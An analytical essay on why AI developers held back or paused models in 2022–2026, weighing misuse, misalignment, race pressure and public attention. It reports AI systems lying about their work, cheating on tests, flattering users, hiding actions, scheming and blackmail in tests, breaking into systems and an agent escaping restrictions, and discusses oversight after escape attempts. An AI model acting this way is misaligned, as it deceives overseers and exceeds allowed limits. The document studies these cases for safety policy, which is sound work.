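Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She added that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open whether its staff could keep using a model that fell short of it.

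Jain also described a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. As an invented example, suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. In 90 of them it should find another way, perhaps because a tool has crashed. In the other 10, the obstacle is a limit that somebody set on purpose. An agent that can't tell the difference and pushes on 60% of the time will complete 54 of the 90 tasks and overstep in 6 of the 10. If training then rewards it for finishing, and it pushes on 90% of the time, it will complete 81 tasks and overstep in 9. Making it give up more easily would lower both numbers. To complete more tasks without overstepping more often, the agent has to learn to distinguish a crashed tool from a deliberate limit, which is much harder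 to teach.

This may be what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI did not know the cause when it cancelled the launch. It planned to investigate while refining the underlying model further. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If OpenAI built it from the same base model, customers got their upgrade roughly two to seven weeks late. Whether OpenAI found the cause in that time matters more than the delay, because further RL could also have taught the model to pass the two evaluations without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

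Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had come out the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI also released the less capable GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time of the cancellation.

The timing also made it unusually hard to start selling an agent that was more likely to overstep, because OpenAI had just stopped its most capable models from using tools after an agent escaped its restrictions. In July, by contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though that model also went beyond its instructions more often than its predecessor. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a nearly finished product because of misalignment, but weaker evidence of what it would do without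 a recent incident.

### Other releases held back, and why

Most of the other known cases have a different explanation.

| Model | Main reason | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misalignment | The whole model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Misuse | General access |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Misuse | The most advanced hacking functions |
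| A Muse model from Meta, 2026 | Safety and security, without further detail | The launch |
| Anthropic's newest models, November 2026 | Misuse | General access |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Misuse, false answers and worry about a race | The whole model, for about seven months |
| The first Claude, 2022–23 | Worry about a race | The whole model, for most of a year |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the partners as 12 large technology and finance companies. The model could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, in hours when expert testers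 said they would have needed weeks. It had found so many flaws that only about 1% had been repaired when Anthropic announced it. The partners needed time to fix the rest before attackers had a similar tool.

That reason concerns misuse, but the model had also shown warning signs of misalignment. In its risk assessment, Anthropic reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", and rare cases in which earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous, consistent goals of its own. Meanwhile, Anthropic's employees were using the model heavily for coding and generating data.

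Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) blurs the two reasons by saying that Anthropic withheld the model "after the model went rogue in testing". Limiting the model to partners and staff would have been an odd remedy if misalignment had been the main worry, because a misaligned model is arguably most dangerous inside the company that built it, where it can work on the company's code and on its own successors.

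In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reports that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, when its safeguards against hacking were not ready, and released one to the public in June. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of wanting only to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei estimated that waiting had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

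Amodei had an obvious interest in making the sacrifice look large. The June release is public record, but the February date comes from Anthropic. The four months also overstate the delay caused by caution, since a developer would normally need some weeks to test a model after training it. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview before customers did, so the company probably kept much of the benefit to its research.

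An unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement despite the restriction, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer. Still, a small leak is much less dangerous than a general release, and Amodei argued that the delay helped many companies prepare for AI models with strong hacking abilities.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Classifiers that detect risky requests pass the most dangerous queries to safer models. According to Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, supporters point out that more than 95% of sessions run on the full model and that over 1,000 hours of outside attacks found no universal way past the safeguards. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for vetted partners.

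So Anthropic could solve most of the problem that had delayed the release without changing the model. A filter can recognise a request to break into a bank, but it is much less useful against a model that oversteps during a harmless task, such as tidying a folder, because nothing in the request is suspicious. A company willing to wait for better filters may therefore be less patient with a warning sign of misalignment. It can measure how many attacks a filter stops and tell when the filter is good enough, whereas an investigation may have no clear end.

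Limited releases also make it harder to apply a company's own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic broke its Responsible Scaling Policy by not publishing a risk discussion on time. The policy requires one when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The complaint depends partly on when a model that only a few companies can use counts as publicly deployed.

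*After Mythos*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests that Mythos may be the first frontier model in years whose developer judged it too dangerous for general release. The paper praises the developer's restraint but warns policymakers not to rely on the precedent. In an earlier case, in 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it, but released it later that year.

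### GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions and Meta's Muse

OpenAI withheld only the most advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, again because of misuse, and sold the rest of the model, which kept most of the revenue. Astra's reasoning was also less revealing, a sign of possible misalignment, but OpenAI responded to that with extra monitoring and did not withhold any functions because of it.

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. This could refer to misuse, misalignment or both. Meta had disclosed a break-in by a Muse model in August, but that incident does not by itself show why the company delayed a launch.

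Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while resisting calls for an industry-wide slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker, he told AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. The delay supported his argument by suggesting that a company can hold a model back without being told to. Outsiders would need to know how long the delay lasted and what Meta changed in that time to judge how strong that support is.

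### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Some coverage confused this with the six-week delay to pretraining that he announced in the same essay. For example, the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is about a release, but most of the article is about training. The training delay was meant to improve security and alignment, whereas Anthropic is holding back releases because its safeguards aren't strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The hold will last until its classifiers improve.

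It's hard to say when the hold began. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, according to Freedom Bunker. The models were stronger than any it had released before, and only vetted organisations could use Mythos. It had also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, defended this record to CNBC, saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The hold must therefore have started after 9 November or cover only models stronger than those on sale.

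Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Meanwhile, its rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it claims first place for the latest on one index of coding agents. Amodei does not say how much the delays cost, and Tech Trenches argues that the products Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule.

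The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is little help in measuring the cost. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares whatever the essay contained.

Outsiders also can't see an unreleased model, so they depend on Anthropic's word that one is waiting. This claim is easier to check than the pretraining delay, which concerned a start date that only Anthropic knew. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among Anthropic's voluntary measures. These evaluators could confirm that a finished model exists and that only the classifiers are delaying its release.

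Anthropic's models had also given it reasons to worry about misalignment. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in its exercise, according to Freedom Bunker. In response to break-ins by its models, Anthropic halted some tests and some training, and it released the next version of Mythos to vetted customers in November. It may well have reduced the behaviour by then, and the institute tested under conditions that ordinary customers don't have. But publicly, at least, Anthropic has given misuse as its reason for restricting releases.

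### GPT-4 and the first Claude

The two best-known earlier delays happened when far fewer companies were competing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. Much of that work aimed to make the model refuse harmful requests and state fewer falsehoods. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for content its rules forbid.

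OpenAI said it took so long partly because it feared a race, which it thought could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this acceleration, but OpenAI launched without the extra wait.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 was only partial. Microsoft put an early version, with less of the safety work, into Bing Chat five weeks before OpenAI's launch, and users soon encountered the chatbot's "Sydney" persona. The delay probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022 on an older model, was already a huge success and no rival was selling anything comparable.

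Anthropic's first delayed release was the original version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude to customers that month, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic delayed the launch because it was worried about the effect on other companies, not because of misalignment or misuse. The delay may have cost Anthropic a lot of money, because ChatGPT became the product that everyone knew while Claude was unreleased. However, nobody can tell how a launch by a small, unknown company in 2022 would have gone, and Anthropic published its explanation only after ChatGPT's success had made the missed opportunity obvious. The delay ended because others had caught up,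 and a company that waits to avoid starting a race has little reason to keep waiting once another company has started it.

### The missing cases

Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a model. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper. Anthropic did announce in April that it was withholding Mythos Preview, but Amodei did not reveal until October, when he was defending the company, that a model of this class had been ready since February. A company can move an unannounced launch date without anyone noticing. If a candidate fails a test, the company can train it further, give the result a new version number and release that. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful before it chose the flattering GPT-4o update, and the public heard of the others only because reporters interviewed its staff.

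Companies also keep some models internal for reasons unrelated to warning signs. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company intended for internal use only. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills because the model had a special purpose. Freedom Bunker repeats a report, from people familiar with internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have far more capable models that they consider too dangerous to release. This second-hand report does not distinguish between the risks of misuse and misalignment.

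The gaps in the record probably aren't random, because companies have more reason to publicise a release they held back over misuse than one they held back over misalignment. Calling a model too dangerous to release can be good advertising when the danger is its skill at hacking, but announcing that a model lies about its work is much less flattering. The single clear misalignment case among the seven here may therefore understate how often developers hold models back for that reason. Alternatively, developers may usually fix or tolerate such faults and launch on time. A list of every model that reached pre-release testing, with the result and what the developer did next, would help show which explanation is right. Anthropic's risk reports already cover some models that it doesn't sell, so publishing such a list would not be a large step for it.

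## What developers and their employees say about race pressure

Companies rarely publish the discussions that led them to release or withhold a model, so most evidence about their motives comes from people who took part. Many of these people own shares, want a particular law or have just resigned. Their statements deserve the most weight when they describe a specific decision or go against the speaker's interest.

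### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They feared that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

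The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison later put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Staff who signed were therefore not defying their managers, and most signatories probably risked little.

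Some of them added blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that companies have incentives to go as fast as they can even if there are risks. Both comments describe general incentives, and neither man named a test his company had cut short, or a warning sign it had left uninvestigated, because a rival was close. Gao's claim turned out to be too strong. By the end of September OpenAI had twice paused training on its latest models without waiting for its rivals, although neither pause lasted much more than two weeks.

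thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count of how many people signed at each company by the evening of the launch. It comes to 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and the count is only as good as those totals. It is also no substitute for a survey, because the other 96% may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not yet heard of the letter.

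For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. Almost all who replied agreed, for example, that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities. But people can agree on what a lab should do and still work under pressure not to do it. It would be more useful to ask a random sample of staff whether, in the past year, they had seen their company shorten an investigation because of a rival's launch, and whether they had seen it do so because of its own deadline. The second question matters because a company without rivals would have deadlines too.

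### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet, and he asked every company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

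He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from studying them. Current models show the faults researchers need to understand.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

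The leaders of rival companies replied within hours, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace in the course of one Saturday. They endorsed rather different things:

- Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. A day later he added that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.
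- Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. He linked it to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

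Zuckerberg disagreed three days later. He argued that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can, which implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. As evidence, he said that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said the market would reward such caution because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He also suggested that labs could do what he said Meta does and devote most of their computing power to products instead of to AI that improves itself.

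This is the most direct denial by a developer that competition prevents caution, and it is partly right. Customers did push Anthropic to reduce the cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But customers also fought to keep GPT-4o, so market pressure discourages only the faults that users notice and dislike. Meta may also have had less to lose by waiting. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and a company that isn't in front has no lead to lose by delaying.

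### Researchers who left

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike did not blame competition for the company's priorities, and a company with no competitors might also put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic, and in July 2026 he signed the letter as an Anthropic employee.

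Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

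Coxon is a fairly credible witness. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he had worked there for only four months, although the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests three years. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that as the pressure grew, the company would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models.

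That admission weakens his own case, which makes it one of the more informative statements on the subject. It isn't conclusive, though, because a pretraining researcher may never see how the company decides what to do about a misbehaving model, and he did not say the same of OpenAI.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still works there and had little to gain by agreeing. His reply supports Coxon's view of the danger more than it supports any claim about how Anthropic has handled particular warning signs.

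### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

In 2024, two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, published *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that uses its models for almost all of its intellectual work, mostly AI research, and catches one of them obviously trying to escape. Employees who already worried about misalignment would want to stop using the model. Their colleagues could reply that a model in such heavy use will sometimes do strange things, that one attempt doesn't prove it has lasting hostile aims, and that a competitor close behind would take the lead if the company stopped. Shlegeris was not confident that the worried employees would win the argument.

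The incidents of 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| What Shlegeris feared | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Staff would dismiss the attempt as a one-off | In public, leaders did the opposite. Amodei called dismissing the Hugging Face break-in a mistake, and Altman agreed on the need for a slower pace |
| The company would cite competitors as a reason to carry on | Signatories of the July letter cited them as a reason for joint action. OpenAI stopped some work and later cited the competitive cost of having done so |
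| The company would keep using the model | OpenAI stopped many research jobs, then restarted them under tighter controls. It does not seem to have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, from sale |

The first row is the weakest evidence against him, because he was writing about arguments inside a company, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how those went. The outcome in the third row was closer to what he feared. OpenAI mostly repaired the environment around its models and resumed, although it later abandoned one training run and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

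Stopping was also easier in the real case than in the imagined one. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. OpenAI's models also did not yet do nearly all of its research, so stopping them for a few days disrupted its work much less than it would in his scenario. But the evidence of bad intent was weaker. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, and a sensible person could take that as a reason to fix the training rather than shut down the model. So the 2026 case shows that a public incident can make a developer stop for a while, but it is weak evidence about whether a private one would.

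### The race to the top

Anthropic's main reply to the charge that it feeds the race is that it has started a "race to the top". In his November essay, which also announced the delay to pretraining, Amodei explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they have reason to copy its practices because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. The recruits who told other companies why they had turned them down did so at Amodei's request.

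He admits that a company pulls the others up more strongly when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that the hiring mechanism exists and usually does some good. But he argues that by running both races, Anthropic encourages others to do the same, which is not worth it if even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei weakens the case for being first by conceding that a company in second place can still push others to improve. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to please Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

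Altman matched the pledge on evaluators the same day, which required only a public promise and no hiring. But thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators all of the promised "employee-like access", partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

A candidate choosing between two job offers can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators or publishes risk reports, but can't easily find out whether it spent three weeks tracing why a model hid its mistakes or just added a filter. If reputation rewards only what outsiders can see, it will spread visible policies more readily than careful investigation of warning signs. Publishing incidents, as OpenAI began to do in September 2026, makes a little more of that investigation visible.

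### Why insiders might exaggerate

Race pressure is a convenient explanation for a company that does not want to slow down, because if no company can slow down alone, none is to blame for not doing so. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it rewrote its safety policy in February. But Altman and Zuckerberg, who disagree about coordination, both said in September that a company can do a lot without waiting for the others.

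The explanation also supports rules that may benefit the leading companies. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule makes everyone develop at half speed, the rival needs eight months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader can sell the better product for four months longer. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking this kind of "regulatory monopoly", and that other critics read his essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. David Sacks, a technology investor, also questioned his motives.

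The executives' positions don't always match their companies' interests, though. Musk supported Amodei even though his company would have more to lose from such a rule than Anthropic. Zuckerberg opposed coordination, which suits a company trying to catch up. Altman told Fortune on the day the essay came out that listing OpenAI's shares in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. Delaying a listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting agreement on X, although a company can have other reasons to delay.

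### Why insiders might say too little

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked for protection against retaliation. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be failing to address them, The Hill reported. Such an agreement could stop an employee from saying publicly that a manager had shortened a test to beat a rival.

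Those who do speak often choose mild words. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly complained that the July letter's reference to "emerging risks" let the public imagine break-ins like the one at Hugging Face while some signatories had human extinction in mind. The organisers probably needed the ambiguity to get so many signatures.

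Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Some of the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI rushed its original launch to get ahead of Google, and an executive who admitted to a similar decision would be giving plaintiffs evidence. Executives take much less legal risk by saying that the whole industry is under pressure than by saying that their own company gave in to it on a certain date, and almost all of the public testimony is about the industry as a whole.

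Some insiders may not notice race pressure. A manager who wants to launch before a rival may sincerely conclude that two days of testing are enough.

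## Whether competition explains the difference between the cases

General testimony about the industry does little to explain why one warning sign led a company to cancel a launch and another led only to a note in a system card. Comparing the cases is a more direct test of whether competition explains the difference. If it does, developers should have chosen quick responses when rivals were close or ahead, and slower ones when they had time to spare.

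### Sixteen decisions

The table lists the decisions for which the public record is good enough. "Public attention" means that the company was already under scrutiny over the behaviour, or over a recent similar incident, when it made its decision. Positions in the race are rough judgements.

| Decision | Trigger | Found before harm? | Response | Position in the race | Public attention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
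| Microsoft, Bing Chat, February 2023 | Insults and threats to users | No | Limits on chat length | Ahead in chatbots, far behind in search | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Cheating on software tests | Yes | Partial fixes, release | Among the leaders | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, launch, April 2025 | Testers' doubts | Yes | Release | Among the leaders | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, withdrawal, April 2025 | Flattery | No | Return to an earlier version | Among the leaders | Yes |
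| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Scheming and blackmail in tests | Yes | Retraining for the scheming, release | Among the leaders | No |
| Google, Gemini break-ins, May 2026 | Break-ins during a test | No | No announced pause | Behind | Not until September |
| OpenAI, long-horizon model, by July 2026 | Getting round restrictions | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Stopped employees' use | Leading | No |
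| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | False reports, exceeding permissions | Mostly | Disclosure, release | Leading | No |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in during a test | No | Stopped many research jobs | Leading | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude break-ins, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | No | Paused some tests and training | Leading | Yes |
| Meta, Muse break-in, August 2026 | Break-in during a test | No | No announced pause in training | Behind | Yes |
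| OpenAI, Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Possible Critical capability | Yes | Paused work that had weaker security | Leading | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch, September 2026 | Less revealing reasoning | Yes | Monitoring, release | Leading | Yes |
| OpenAI, escaped agent, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | No, but the harm was minor | 11-day halt, abandoned run | Leading | Yes |
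| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dishonesty, overstepping | Yes | Cancelled launch | Leading | Yes |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay, November 2026 | No incident | Does not apply | Six-week delay | Leading | Yes |

Competition hardly varies in this table. In every case since 2025, the company had strong rivals at most a few months away, so competition cannot explain why the responses differ. It may still have made all of the responses quicker, but comparing these cases can't show that.

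Public attention does vary between the cases, and it fits the responses better than competition does. Excluding Anthropic's November delay, which followed no warning sign, companies stopped something or withdrew a model in six of the nine cases with public attention and in one of the six without it. Whether harm had already happened matters less. Companies did so in four of the seven cases where it had and in three of the eight where it had not.

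The GPT-4o update is the clearest comparison. OpenAI launched it on 24 April 2025 despite its testers' doubts and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its rivals did not change in those four days, but users complained. The complaints both embarrassed OpenAI and gave it better evidence, so the case can't show which mattered more.

OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September follow the same pattern. Competition had not eased in between, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 a few days before the cancellation. But OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face break-in and an agent's escape. The decisions are not independent, because the break-in influenced most of what OpenAI did for the rest of the year.

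### Companies that were behind

After the break-ins of 2026, the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced pauses, while Google and Meta did not. This fits the idea that companies that are behind take more risks, though the race experiments found only weak support for it. But if two of the four had paused for reasons unrelated to their position, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that they were the two leaders. OpenAI's incident was also by far the largest, and Meta says it later held back a Muse model for several months.

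An older pair of decisions is a closer match because both concerned GPT-4. In February 2023 Microsoft put an early version of the model into Bing while OpenAI was still holding it back. OpenAI had a hit in ChatGPT and could wait. Microsoft had a small share of web search and saw a chance to take customers from Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The company that was behind in its market released the model first, although Microsoft may also have been less worried about it than OpenAI was.

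Microsoft presented the new Bing the day after Google announced its own chatbot, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. This timing suggests that companies watch each other closely. It doesn't by itself show that anyone shortened a test, because a company can finish its tests and then choose a launch date to upstage a rival.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

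OpenAI seems to have fitted GPT-4o's safety testing to the launch date. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had completed its tests for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet the May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the best way to do them.

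In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days to examine OpenAI's new models, when they had once had months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

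This is the most direct evidence that competition affected safety work, because the people who described the change also named its cause. But they were anonymous, and the number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of care. Automated tests can cover in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2022, and a small update to a model OpenAI has already tested needs less work than a new model. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of, the kind the GPT-4 tester described. The trend has not clearly reversed. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026, though OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo work inside the company for four months.

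Two models came out in the spring of 2025 without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. That argument is defensible, since OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models, but developers could still build agents on GPT-4.1.

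Google was trying to catch up at the time and OpenAI was not, so the missing reports came from both leaders and followers. A company may have run the tests without publishing a report, but outsiders then can't find out whether the tests turned up a warning sign or what the company did about it.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

Race pressure should be strongest when pausing hurts a company most. OpenAI says that its September halt did it real competitive harm, but it has not published a figure, and public data show no obvious loss of customers.

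Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate card provider that can see which AI services its customers pay for. In October 2026, 40.6% of the firms on Ramp paid OpenAI, the same share as a year earlier. The share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% over that year, but comparing two Octobers doesn't show how much of the rise followed OpenAI's pauses. The monthly figures are evidence against a link, since spending on Anthropic's models through Ramp fell by 13% in September, when OpenAI stopped training.

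OpenAI's revenue also kept growing. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which relays a Financial Times report, includes the company's claim that annualised revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter. That quarter ended the day before training resumed, so it contains nearly all of OpenAI's pauses. The article also says that the number of business customers doubled, whereas Freedom Bunker reports the same claim as a doubling of revenue from businesses. Freedom Bunker's version is easier to reconcile with Ramp's flat share.

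Customers had little reason to leave, because they were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. A training pause costs money later, when the next model is late. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of OpenAI's growth came from new models and that the 11-day halt delayed each of them by 11 days. At 70% growth a quarter, revenue would then be about 6% lower than without the halt for as long as the growth continued. The true loss is probably smaller, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and some of its growth comes from finding new customers for old models.

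Investors did become harder to please. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had moved its stock market listing into the first half of 2027. TechCentral.ie attributes this to the company's losses of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, demand for Anthropic's shares and general doubts about returns on AI, and does not mention the pauses.

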